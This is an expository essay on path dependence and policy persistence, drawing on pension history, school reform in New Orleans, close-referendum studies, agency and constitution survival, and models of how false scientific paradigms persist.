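The cost of switching to another pension system rises as the existing one matures. On the day it starts, nobody has earned a pension, so the government can cancel it at no cost. If workers earn a fortieth of their pension with each year of contributions, the government owes a quarter of a full pension to someone who has contributed for ten years and a full pension to someone who has contributed for forty. This is path dependence in the narrow sense, although the cost levels off once most people have contributed for their whole careers.

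### How American Social Security lasted

Social Security, the American state pension, dates from 1935. According to Alan Jacobs, in *Policymaking as Political Constraint* (2009), its success was almost impossible to predict at the start. Its only income was a tax on wages, which fell most heavily on people who could least afford it. It was also a funded scheme, meaning the government would save the contributions for later pensions instead of spending them on current ones. Workers would therefore face high taxes and low benefits for decades.

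Congress began to abandon the funded design within four years. In 1939 it brought forward the first monthly pensions from 1942 to 1940 and added benefits for dependants and survivors. During the 1940s it repeatedly postponed planned tax increases. The first monthly cheque went to Ida May Fuller, who had paid $24.75 in payroll tax. She lived to 100 and collected $22,888.92.

Hardly anyone had begun to benefit from the original path, so it was easy to leave. Leaving the pay-as-you-go system that replaced it became expensive only as people built up claims.

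Derthick (2004), looking back on her history of the programme, recalled asking how such a formidable institution had developed "with so little contention". One reason is that a young pay-as-you-go system has many contributors and few pensioners, so Congress could raise benefits without large tax increases. Her history also emphasised that the officials who ran the programme pressed for its expansion and shaped the agenda of the councils that advised Congress on it.

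By 1981, Social Security had tens of millions of pensioners. When the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the cuts. In 2005 President George W. Bush, newly re-elected with Republican majorities in both houses, proposed letting younger workers move part of their payroll tax into personal accounts. The government would still have had to pay existing pensioners, so it would have had to borrow trillions of dollars over the following decades. Congress never voted on the plan.

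The cost of paying twice was an obstacle in 2005, but Bush also faced united Democrats, a large campaign by the older people's lobby AARP, and many voters who liked the programme. We cannot tell from one defeat how much each of these mattered.

### Policies that gain and lose supporters

Political scientists often cite AARP, which grew along with Social Security, as an example of policy feedback. The pension gave older Americans more money and free time, and a shared interest that parties and lobbyists could appeal to.

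The sociologist Theda Skocpol found an earlier example in the federal pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War. As the pensions became more generous, more veterans joined their main organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for further increases. But many Americans came to associate these pensions with political patronage. In Skocpol's account, this made it harder to introduce a general old-age pension before the 1930s.

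In such histories it is hard to tell whether a policy made its beneficiaries politically active or politicians rewarded people who were already active. A Mexican anti-poverty programme offered a better test, because the government chose at random which villages would receive cash payments first. Ana De La O reported in 2013 that turnout and support for the governing party were higher in those villages. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later corrected the data and found no effect on support for the governing party. Policy feedback may still work through organised groups, as it did with the veterans, but a generous benefit doesn't reliably win votes for the party that provides it.

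Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argued in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* that researchers had paid too much attention to policies that strengthen themselves, and that policies often weaken their own support. In a later article, they described three ways this happens. A policy can impose unexpected losses on organised groups, politicians can exploit voters' dislike of losses, and new alternatives can appear that make the old policy look worse.

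In 1988, Congress added protection against very large medical bills to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Better-off pensioners had to pay for much of it through a surcharge of up to $800 in the first year, and many of them already had similar cover. After they protested strongly, Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. The protesters were largely the same people who defended Social Security, and AARP had supported the new benefit. But they saw the costs immediately, before most people had received anything, whereas Social Security's first recipients, such as Ida May Fuller, received far more than they had paid.

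Jacobs and Weaver also questioned the assumption that positive feedback produces stability. Social Security's popularity, for example, helped persuade Congress in 1972 to raise benefits by 20 percent and link them to inflation, using a formula that turned out to overcompensate new retirees. The programme was soon short of money, and Congress had to pass rescue packages in 1977 and 1983.

Galvin and Thurston (2017) note in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold. Anyone who counts on a new law to create its own defenders should ask who will benefit, how soon, and whether those people will notice.

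### New Orleans after the flood

The ideal test of how much vested interests matter by themselves would be to remove them and change nothing else. Terry Moe thinks Hurricane Katrina came close to doing this in New Orleans.

Moe, who has long supported school choice and criticised teachers' unions, argued in *A History of Dashed Hopes* (2011) that special interests had repeatedly blocked school reform in the United States. He blames school boards and superintendents as well as unions. Their power and prestige also depend on how schools are organised, as City Journal explains in a review of his later book on New Orleans. The American political system gives such groups many opportunities to stop a bill, and reformers usually have to defeat them at every one.

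Before Hurricane Katrina, the New Orleans schools were among the worst in Louisiana, and the people who benefited from their jobs and contracts could resist major change. The storm flooded most of the city in August 2005. In November the state legislature transferred more than 100 schools from the local board to a state agency. The board dismissed about 7,500 employees, and the teachers' union lost its contract the following year. Within a decade, more than nine in ten pupils attended charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently managed.

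Moe calls the storm a natural experiment. The Hoover Institution (2019), where he is a fellow, summarises his conclusion that officials who had previously made small improvements became revolutionaries once the old power was gone. If he is right, officials had wanted larger changes before the storm but had not attempted them because they expected to fail, which is an example of the second face of power.

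The speed of the change is good evidence that vested interests had been holding it back. Louisiana had created the state agency in 2003 to take over failing schools, but it had taken over only a handful in New Orleans before the storm. The same state government took over most of the system within three months after the storm.

But the flood changed much more than the balance of power. It destroyed buildings and scattered pupils and teachers across the country, so the city would have had to rebuild even the old system almost from nothing. Existing schools normally have an advantage over new ones because their set-up costs have already been paid, and the flood wiped out much of that advantage. It also brought in federal money, charities and young teachers from elsewhere. CRPE's *What New Orleans Can Teach Us About the Forces Blocking Change*, a sympathetic review by an education research centre,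 stresses how many changes happened at once. With only one city to study, we cannot tell which of them would have been enough.

Wisconsin is a rough comparison. In 2011 the state took away most of the bargaining rights of its teachers' unions, and the unions lost many members. School districts gained more control over pay, but elected boards continued to run most schools. This suggests that weakening the unions is not enough by itself to change who runs the schools. It doesn't refute Moe, though, because the school boards and superintendents were still in place.

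The new system in New Orleans soon had vested interests of its own. When Louisiana returned the schools to the elected local board in 2018, state law protected the charter schools' control over their staff and budgets. Managers, teachers and parents who had chosen these schools now had reasons to defend them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the powerful group stays the same whatever happens, leaves out what happened in New Orleans, where changing the institutions also changed who had the power to defend them.

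### Do institutions sustain themselves?

In a working paper, the political scientist Herman Schwartz questions whether increasing returns explain the stability of institutions at all. A technology may become more valuable with each new user, but it is much less clear that an electoral system becomes more valuable to voters with each election. It may last only because the parties that won under it control the votes needed to change it. In that case, the system's stability comes from those parties' power and may end when that power shifts.

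Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that there is "nothing automatic" about institutional stability. Institutions distribute resources unequally, so their supporters have to keep defending them and settling disputes about what the rules mean. In one of their examples, Dan Slater argues that President Suharto ruled Indonesia for so long because he kept building and rebuilding coalitions.

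They also object to the common picture of long periods of stability interrupted by sudden crises. Much change happens gradually, in four ways:

| Type of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Market institutions spread at the expense of state control in China |
| Layering | New rules are added to old ones | European governments add voluntary private pensions to public ones |
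| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effects change with circumstances | Japan's cities grow without gaining a fair share of parliamentary seats |
| Conversion | People use existing rules for a new purpose | The YMCA turns from a religious mission into a community organisation |

Mahoney and Thelen predict the type of change from how easily opponents can block it and how much freedom officials have in applying the rules. When blocking is easy, reformers tend to use layering if officials have little freedom and drift if officials have a lot. When blocking is hard, reformers tend to use displacement if officials have little freedom and conversion if officials have a lot.

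The scheme is useful, but some of the examples do not fit it well. Japan's seat allocation drifted even though it was a precise rule that left officials little discretion. Another precise rule, the US federal minimum wage, stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024, while inflation reduced its value by about a third. Opponents of an increase only had to prevent a new vote. Drift seems to depend less on vague wording than on whether a rule adjusts automatically when circumstances change.

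Ambiguous rules can change a great deal without a new vote. Congress deliberately created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964. But the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, following the political scientist Robert Lieberman, describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

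People who benefit from an institution can also undermine it. In the same book, Ato Onoma describes how Kenyans in the 1960s pooled their savings in companies that bought farms from departing white settlers and divided the land among shareholders. These companies were so successful that people trusted their share certificates. In the 1970s, politicians began to exploit this trust by selling certificates without enough land to back them, and used the money and the promise of land to win elections. The fraud gradually destroyed public trust in the certificates. By May 1980, only a third of one company's 6,000 members had received their plots.

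Gradual change is compatible with path dependence. Conservatives in Europe added private pensions partly because they could not abolish the public ones, which is a sign that the public system was hard to remove. But when an institution changes gradually, how much of it has persisted depends on what we count. The Social Security programme has lasted since 1935, while its original funded design lasted only a few years. A historian who looks only at the statute book will overestimate how much has persisted if a law keeps its name but loses most of its effect.

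### Comparison and hindsight

Comparing similar institutions of different ages can help separate rising switching costs from other explanations. In 1978 Britain introduced an earnings-related state pension to supplement its much older basic pension. Margaret Thatcher's government proposed abolishing the new scheme in 1985, but retreated after protests, partly about the cost of paying for existing pensions while also saving for new ones. In 1986 it instead cut future benefits and encouraged workers to leave for private pensions, which millions did. Reagan could not make a comparable switch in the United States, where Social Security was about forty years older. Path dependence predicts this difference, since few British workers had yet built up large claims.

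Thatcher also had a secure majority in a system where one parliamentary vote could change the law, while Reagan needed the agreement of a Democratic House of Representatives. Comparing the two pensions within Britain avoids such differences, because the same government faced the same rules. The government kept the basic pension, but in 1980 it stopped linking increases to wages and linked them to prices alone. The pension then fell behind wages for decades. Its age seems to have protected it from abolition but not from this decline.

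Chile shows that even an old pension system can be replaced. In 1981 its military government, which did not have to face voters, moved new workers into individual accounts and paid existing pensions out of the general budget. The armed forces kept their own old pension system, which suggests that vested interests mattered there too.

With so few cases, researchers can rarely rule out every other difference between countries as the cause. Comparisons are better at refuting strong claims, such as that no country can leave a pay-as-you-go system, than at measuring how much each mechanism contributes. They are most convincing when there is also evidence of the mechanism itself, such as ministers who wanted to switch but dropped the idea when they saw the cost.

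Hindsight can also mislead, because an institution that has lasted can easily look as though it was bound to last. Pierson warns against explaining an institution by the purpose it serves today, since it may have begun by accident or for a reason that no longer applies. It is equally easy to underestimate the founders' foresight. Mahoney and Thelen, summarising Jacobs, say that Roosevelt chose to finance Social Security through contributions to stop populists from expanding it recklessly, and that the same feature later gave it unanticipated protection against conservatives. Yet in 1941 Roosevelt told an adviser that because of the payroll tax, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". He may have planned this from the beginning, but he said it with the benefit of hindsight, six years after the law passed.

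## Statistical evidence on how long policies and institutions last

Social Security's survival doesn't by itself show that the 1935 vote mattered, since a later Congress might have passed something similar. To measure counterfactual persistence, a researcher also has to find out what happened where people rejected an arrangement.

Suppose 100 towns ban smoking in restaurants and 100 otherwise identical towns reject a ban. Fifty years later, 90 of the first group have a ban, but so do 85 of the second. Most of the bans survived, but the original votes changed the share of towns with a ban by only 5 percentage points. If instead 50 of the first group and 5 of the second had a ban, far fewer bans would have survived, but the votes would have made a difference of 45 points.

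Real towns differ, and those that pass a ban easily probably have fewer smokers. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would mistake a lasting difference in opinion for a lasting effect of the vote.

### A century of close referendums

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by looking only at close results. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, the study follows more than 800 policies that were put to close referendums in US states since 1900. A referendum counts as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, which is usually 50 percent.

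When a million people vote, the difference between 49.8 and 50.2 percent is 4,000 votes, which bad weather could account for. States where a policy narrowly passed should therefore resemble states where one narrowly failed, except for the result. A regression discontinuity design estimates how the chance of having the policy later varies with the share of the vote, and measures the jump at 50 percent.

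A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first few years or decades, and few did after that. So about half of the narrowly passed policies that survived would probably have become law anyway, while the other half seem to exist because of a few thousand votes a century earlier.

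The estimated gap starts at 100 percentage points on the day of the vote and takes about 50 years to fall by half. If it kept halving every 50 years, it would be 25 points after a century, but the estimate is more than 40, so reversals evidently become rarer with time. However, the 100-year estimate can only come from referendums held before the mid-1920s, which may not be typical of later ones.

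Freitas-Groff tested whether the policies lasted because they were too trivial for anyone to repeal, using ratings of each policy's impact on a five-point scale and official forecasts of its effect on state budgets. Neither measure predicted how long the effect of the vote lasted. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the gap larger, because states often repeal such laws. The results were much the same across topics and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Smaller samples of bills in Congress and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern over shorter periods.

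### Why the results last

One possible explanation is policy feedback. In a theory by the economists Coate and Morris, a policy encourages its beneficiaries to act in ways that make it more valuable to them later. For example, a farmer might buy special machinery for a subsidised crop. But Freitas-Groff found no evidence that the policies in the study created their own support, or that voters changed their minds in response to them.

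The best-fitting explanation is a fall in salience. Proposals tend to reach the ballot when public interest in an issue is unusually high, and interest usually then falls back toward its ordinary level, an example of regression to the mean. Suppose a state votes on bottle deposits after a summer of badly littered beaches. Ten years later, most voters may disagree with the result, but nobody cares enough to draft a new proposal, collect signatures and pay for a campaign.

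Even without increasing returns, a policy can last for a long time because it is rarely put to a new vote. Suppose the issue returns to the ballot with probability *p* each year, and each new vote is a coin toss regardless of earlier results. Proposals that originally passed will then be more likely to be in force after *t* years than those that failed. The gap is (1 − *p*)^*t*, the chance that no new vote has taken place. If *p* is 1 percent, the gap is still 37 percentage points after a century. If *p* is 5 percent, it is less than 1 point. This calculation assumes that the policy never becomes more useful to anyone or harder to repeal.

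Freitas-Groff found some support for the salience explanation in the differences between policies. The effect of a vote faded faster if the issue had received a lot of news coverage before the election cycle, or if the policy directly affected more people. These differences were modest, and the rest of the argument relies mainly on ruling out alternatives. A general preference for the status quo might also contribute to persistence. Repeated polls on the same minor state laws would provide stronger evidence, but few exist for most of the period.

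If the explanation is right, the persistence is large but may be fragile. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of the project, concludes that many policies are out of line with social welfare. A close vote disappoints nearly half of voters whichever side wins, so the result need not have been a mistake at the time. The problem arises when public opinion later changes but the law stays the same.

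The example that Freitas-Groff used to introduce the paper in 2023 fits this explanation less well. Oregon had an income tax and Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made almost a century earlier. But Washington's voters approved an income tax in 1932, and the state's supreme court struck it down the next year. Voters there have rejected several income taxes since, including one in 2010. The difference between the two states lasted even though people in Washington had not forgotten about the issue.

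### What close votes leave out

Taxes are also unusual because a state can set them at any level. If a proposed tax is defeated, its supporters can propose a lower rate, and bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. In such cases the first defeat may affect how large a policy is more than whether it exists.

Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if the state had some version of it, but this misses different policies with similar effects. A state that votes against banning cages for hens might later pay farmers to leave the egg business, and the hens could end up nearly as well off. Such substitutes should be easier to find for some topics than for others, so the similar results across topics suggest that missing them is not a large problem. There were too few votes on any one kind of policy to tell whether the results differ for, say, pollution rules.

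More popular proposals would have a better chance of passing later if they failed the first time. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that for proposals with more than 55 percent support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years.

Proposing a policy that nobody else is working on may matter more than winning a close vote on one that already has organised supporters. After a narrow defeat, those supporters can try again, and their later victories reduce the measured gap between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points, compared with no campaign. This estimate assumes that passing a policy has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one.

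### Towns that vote again

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, looked more closely at what supporters do after a defeat. They used 1,640 referendums held between 1988 and 2012 in which American towns and cities decided whether to pay for preserving open land. Like Freitas-Groff, they compared narrow wins with narrow losses.

Within five years, places where a land preservation referendum had narrowly failed held 0.47 more such referendums than places where one had narrowly passed, and they passed 0.28 more. The difference in referendums held was already 0.3 after one year. About half of the second attempts succeeded. The comparison can't show whether the losing places held more votes than they otherwise would have or the winning places held fewer, since a town that has just bought land to preserve may not want to buy more.

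Places that narrowly passed a referendum began with one success, and places that narrowly rejected one began with none. If the second group then passed an average of 0.28 more referendums than the first over the next five years, 72 percent of the initial difference remained. On average, funding for land preservation never caught up in the places that first voted no. Both studies suggest that a narrow defeat is often reversed early, but that most of the difference remains if it isn't.

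Supporters seldom changed their proposals much between attempts. Most kept the same method of payment, and after a narrow defeat there was no clear tendency to ask for less money. Yet where the first vote had failed by less than 10 percentage points, the margin improved by 10.7 points at the next attempt, compared with 4.4 points where the first vote had narrowly succeeded. Repetition may have won people over, but Gill and colleagues point out that regression to the mean could also explain a better result after a bad one. Their data also don't show whether a second referendum concerned the same piece of land.

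### How many institutions survive

Close votes rarely decide whether a country keeps its constitution or an organisation keeps its members, so most research on institutions counts survivors rather than comparing close votes. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's figures on American associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or more than 0.5 percent for groups open to only one sex. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) covers federal agencies, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) covers constitutions, and *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) covers organisations whose members are states.

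| Institutions | Number studied | How many lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Large US associations founded before 1900 | 40 | 10 still had more than 1 percent of the population in the late 1990s |
| US federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 426 | 175 still existed at the end of 1997 |
| National constitutions | Several hundred | Half lasted more than 19 years |
| International organisations created from 1815 to 2005 | 561 | 343 still existed in 2015 |

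Pierson takes Skocpol's associations as strong evidence of positive feedback. Nineteen of the 40 stayed above the 1 percent mark for at least five decades, and many that fell below it were still very large. But Skocpol chose associations that had already become huge, so her figures can't show how long a typical association lasts. They also can't show whether feedback kept the survivors going or whether Americans simply continued to want what they offered.

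### Agencies that die on paper

Government agencies have a reputation for lasting forever. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 15 percent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. In Lewis's data, 251 of 426 agencies, or 59 percent, had ended by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article incorrectly gives 62 percent.

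Part of the difference comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency founded and closed between those dates and understated how often agencies closed. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

Estimates of how long agencies last depend partly on what counts as termination. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it set up a new board in the Department of Transportation to carry on the remaining work. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions have changed, even if its staff and some of its functions continue elsewhere. Someone studying whether the government still regulates railways would classify this case differently.

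Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, avoided the question by following the employees. He used 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to track the staff of agencies that Congress had closed after they were widely thought to have failed. The closures did not make most of them more likely to leave their jobs, and their pay did not suffer. In 1974, for example, Congress replaced the much-criticised regulator of commodity futures with a new commission and transferred the staff to it.

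The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, is one of the exceptions. It had recovered about a billion dollars since 1951, but by the early 1970s it was understaffed and mostly pursued small firms. Its law expired regularly unless Congress renewed it. After lobbying by the defence industry, Congress let the law expire in 1976. It stopped funding the board in 1979, although a new chairman had begun to recover more money. Libgober suggests that the industry could tolerate the board only while it was weak. An expiry date reverses the usual advantage of the status quo, because opponents only have to prevent a vote to end the policy.

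Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency termination. An agency's risk of termination in a given year was about 67 percent higher if the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and about half as high if a law rather than an executive decision had created the agency. Because an agency needs money every year, the people who fought over it get regular reminders of it, unlike the supporters and opponents of a forgotten referendum.

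If agencies became steadily more entrenched, their risk of termination should fall as they age. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, using some of Kaufman's data, found that the risk did not consistently rise or fall with age. This is evidence against a simple increasing-returns explanation, although an agency's opponents may also grow stronger over time.

### Constitutions and international organisations

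About half of constitutions last no longer than 19 years, the age at which Thomas Jefferson thought they should expire so that the dead would not rule the living. *Well constituted constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007), which reports early figures from the same research project as that estimate, puts the average at 16 years, with about 10 in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. By a different count, western European constitutions adopted since 1789 have lasted about 77 years on average.

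Tom Ginsburg, one of the researchers, noted "a lot of infant mortality" among constitutions. This pattern can appear even if constitutions do not become more secure as they age, because some may be more fragile than others from the start. Suppose 50 fragile constitutions each have a 10 percent chance of ending in any year, and 50 robust ones each have a 1 percent chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 percent. After 30 years, about 2 of the fragile ones and 37 of the robust ones are left, so the average risk has fallen to 1.5 percent, although each constitution's own risk has not changed.

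In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) treated ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and found that wars and other crises also destabilise them. They argued in a later book that good design lowers the risk considerably. Making rules very hard to change can shorten their life. A constitution that is fairly easy to amend tends to last longer, probably because people can change a clause without replacing the whole document.

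A constitution can also last for decades without having much effect. The Soviet constitution of 1936 lasted 41 years, but the state did not honor its guarantee of freedom of speech. Countries often copy much of the old constitution into a new one, so an old constitution's rules can remain in force after it is replaced.

International organisations raise the same difficulty. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but the United Nations took over some of its work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that states often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. Organisations that survive can also be inactive. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning, though many of the others still existed on paper.

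Organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. A coordination effect would produce this pattern, but useful organisations also attract more members, and a simple correlation can't separate the two explanations. Size seems to help in other ways too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death, so many deaths have little to do with an organisation's design.

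### Cities where boats once stopped

Counts of surviving institutions would be more informative if researchers knew why each one began and when that reason disappeared. Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin's *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012) describes a case in which both are known, the location of American cities.

Rivers in the south-eastern United States drop over rapids where the hills meet the coastal plain. Boats coming up from the sea had to stop there, and workers carried the goods round the rapids by land. Traders and warehouses gathered at these sites, known as portages, and towns such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up around them. Canals and railways later made the portages unnecessary. The rapids had also powered mills, but cheaper sources of energy ended that advantage.

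Bleakley and Lin compared portage sites with other places along the same rivers and the same line of rapids, and found that the old portage sites are still much more densely populated. If people had stayed only because of the old buildings and roads, the cities there should have declined slowly as these wore out, but they did not. Bleakley and Lin thought increasing returns were the better explanation, because firms and workers gain from being near each other wherever the first ones happened to settle.

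This is good evidence of counterfactual persistence, since nearby stretches of river without rapids show roughly what would have happened without a portage. The mechanism here is also probably increasing returns, unlike in the case of the referendums.

Many other studies of long-run persistence rely on much weaker comparisons. They typically show that the location of some historical feature, such as a medieval institution, predicts incomes or attitudes in the same places today. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly argued that many of these results could have arisen by chance, because neighbouring places tend to be alike.

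Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a standard calculation can overstate the strength of a result. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 districts, made up of ten regions with ten identical districts each. There are only ten independent observations, but a standard calculation treats them as 100, which makes the result look about three times as large relative to its margin of error as it is. A pattern that chance would produce in about a third of trials then looks like one that chance would produce about once in 600.

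Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced their historical variables with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In many cases, the random numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real variables did. This removes much of the statistical support for the historical claims, though it does not prove them false. Freitas-Groff's result is less exposed to this criticism because it compares votes that narrowly passed with votes that narrowly failed. Neighbouring states often share a history and a political outlook, but the luck that puts a vote at 50.2 percent rather than 49.8 isn't correlated between them.

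## Evidence on the persistence of ideas in science and policy

A law that passes by a few thousand votes stays in force until somebody repeals it, but no law requires an economist to keep using a theory she no longer believes. If nothing else kept ideas in use, a mistaken one should not last long after the first good argument against it.

An economist who shares a theory with her colleagues has learned its vocabulary and techniques, and they can follow papers that use them. Editors know whom to ask for a review, and her students need topics that will get them jobs. Nobody forces her to keep the theory, but if she abandons it alone, she loses much of this. Ideas can therefore have learning and coordination effects much like those of keyboard layouts. The question is whether these effects are strong enough to keep an idea in place when the evidence contradicts it.

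### Mental maps

People seldom know enough about a complicated subject to work out the best choice. Denzau and North (1994) observed in *Shared Mental Models* that under uncertainty people act partly on myths, dogmas and "half-baked" theories. They argued that learning makes these ideas path dependent, and that the institutions people base on them become path dependent too. Both the ideas and the institutions can produce poor results for a long time.

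People who filter out information that doesn't fit their mental maps, as Pierson describes, can move further apart even when they read the same evidence. Suppose two officials disagree about whether long prison sentences deter burglars. They read the same 100 studies, of which 40 find a deterrent effect and 60 do not. Each official accepts every study that supports her view and dismisses half of the others. The believer counts 40 studies for deterrence and 30 against, while the sceptic counts 20 for and 60 against. Both become more confident in their original views, so their final beliefs depend on their initial ones.

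If 80 of the studies had found no effect, the believer would have counted 20 for and 40 against even after filtering, and she should have changed her mind. Filtering therefore matters most where the evidence is mixed, as it often is in politics.

First impressions should matter a great deal if the filter works this way. Pierson mentions a marketing executive for America's National Football League who wanted to get a football into children's hands by age six, before anyone gave them a basketball.

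People find it harder to abandon a model they share with colleagues than one they use alone. For example, an official who privately loses faith in her ministry's economic model still has to write forecasts that her colleagues can use. But we can't tell from this whether a whole profession can stay wrong when some of its members are right.

### How a false theory can win

Milton Friedman thought that a lack of experiments would slow the elimination of bad theories but not prevent it. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a model to examine this claim. A paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, is the framework of theory and method within which scientists do their ordinary work.

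The model has two theories. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Established scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's theory and keep it for life. One established scientist, picked at random, then decides whether each student gets a permanent job. The better theory tends to produce better research, so a fair judge rejects its students less often.

Let *α* be the chance that a fair judge rejects a student of the better theory, and *β* the chance that a fair judge hires a student of the worse one. The chance of rejecting a student of the worse theory, 1 − *β*, is the field's power, by analogy with a statistical test's power to detect a false hypothesis. Judges also favour their own side by a factor *ε*:

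| | Judge holds the better theory | Judge holds the worse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a student of the better theory | (1 − *ε*)*α* | (1 + *ε*)*α* |
| Chance of hiring a student of the worse theory | (1 − *ε*)*β* | (1 + *ε*)*β* |

Suppose *α* is 0.4, *β* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.2. Fair judges would hire 60 percent of the better theory's students and 50 percent of the worse theory's. But if all the judges hold the worse theory, they would hire 52 percent of the better theory's students and 60 percent of the worse theory's. The worse theory then gains ground, although its followers do worse research and are no more biased than their rivals.

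The hiring rates are equal when the share of established scientists who hold the better theory is

*σ*\* = ½ [1 − (1 − *α* − *β*) / ((*α* + *β*)*ε*)]

which is 22 percent in this example. If the better theory starts above that share, it eventually takes over, and if it starts below, it dies out. This is path dependence in the narrow sense, because every new supporter improves the prospects of the next one.

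Modestly better evidence removes the trap. If fair judges rejected 60 percent of the worse theory's students instead of 50, even a field full of biased judges would hire 52 percent of the better theory's students and 48 percent of the others. The better theory would then win from any starting point. In general, this happens when 1 − *β* is at least *α* + *ε*/(1 + *ε*). If the evidence hardly distinguishes the theories, *σ*\* approaches one half however small the bias is, so a new theory has to start with a majority.

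Without any bias, the better theory always wins, as Friedman expected, but this can take much longer than a human lifetime. If *α* and *β* are as before and each established scientist trains one student every five years, the better theory takes about 220 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of the field.

Akerlof and Michaillat found that the trap remains even if a committee makes the decision, or if followers of the better theory train more students. One of their historical examples is Copernicus's Sun-centred model, which he published in 1543 and which won few converts for almost a century. After 1609, Galileo's telescopes showed moons orbiting Jupiter and phases of Venus that the old Earth-centred model could hardly explain, and belief in the new model spread quickly.

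The timing fits the model, but this case is poor evidence of bias. Before the telescope, an astronomer with no loyalty to either theory could reasonably have waited for better observations. Within eight years of the publication of Copernicus's book, Erasmus Reinhold had used its methods to compute an important set of astronomical tables, though he did not believe that the Earth moved.

### Evidence that doctors did not have to use

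Good evidence helps only if the people who decide on careers take it into account. Akerlof and Michaillat think doctors failed to do this for a long time.

In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients whose doctors had bled them in the first four days of illness with patients bled between days five and nine. The death rate was 76 percent higher in the early group. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, since anyone first bled on day five had already survived four days. It was still a good reason to investigate further, but most doctors ignored it. They saw their job as judging the patient in front of them, and did not want to give up a familiar treatment because of "somebody else's numbers", as the historian John Harley Warner put it. Editions of William Osler's influential textbook recommended a local form of bloodletting for robust patients as late as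 1942.

Surgeons resisted evidence in a similar way in the twentieth century. Radical mastectomy, the standard American operation for breast cancer, removed the breast together with chest muscle and lymph nodes. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic suggesting that patients survived as long after much smaller operations. In 1968 surgeons still chose the radical operation in 86 percent of cases. A large randomised trial, published 20 years after Crile's article, found no difference in mortality.

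Crile's patients were not randomly assigned, so a careful surgeon could have doubted his figures. That doubt was a reason to run the trial, but leading cancer surgeons fiercely opposed it. Surgeons qualified by showing that they could perform the existing operation well, so a trainee gained little by asking whether it was necessary. Learning effects and gatekeeping reinforced each other, and years of practice also gave senior surgeons a vested interest in the old technique.

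### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The model of false paradigms contains an extreme version of this idea, in which established scientists never change their minds, although real scientists do. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that several researchers have tested whether older scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than younger ones and have found little evidence that they do.

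Azoulay's team studied ordinary research rather than revolutions. They identified 452 leading life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that compares the content of papers, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive. They excluded the stars' own papers so that the totals could not fall merely because a star had stopped writing.

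After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and the gap kept growing for years. The increase was about 38 percent for papers that later ranked among the most-cited 1 percent, with no clear change among the least-cited quarter. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on more recent research and tended not to build on the star's work.

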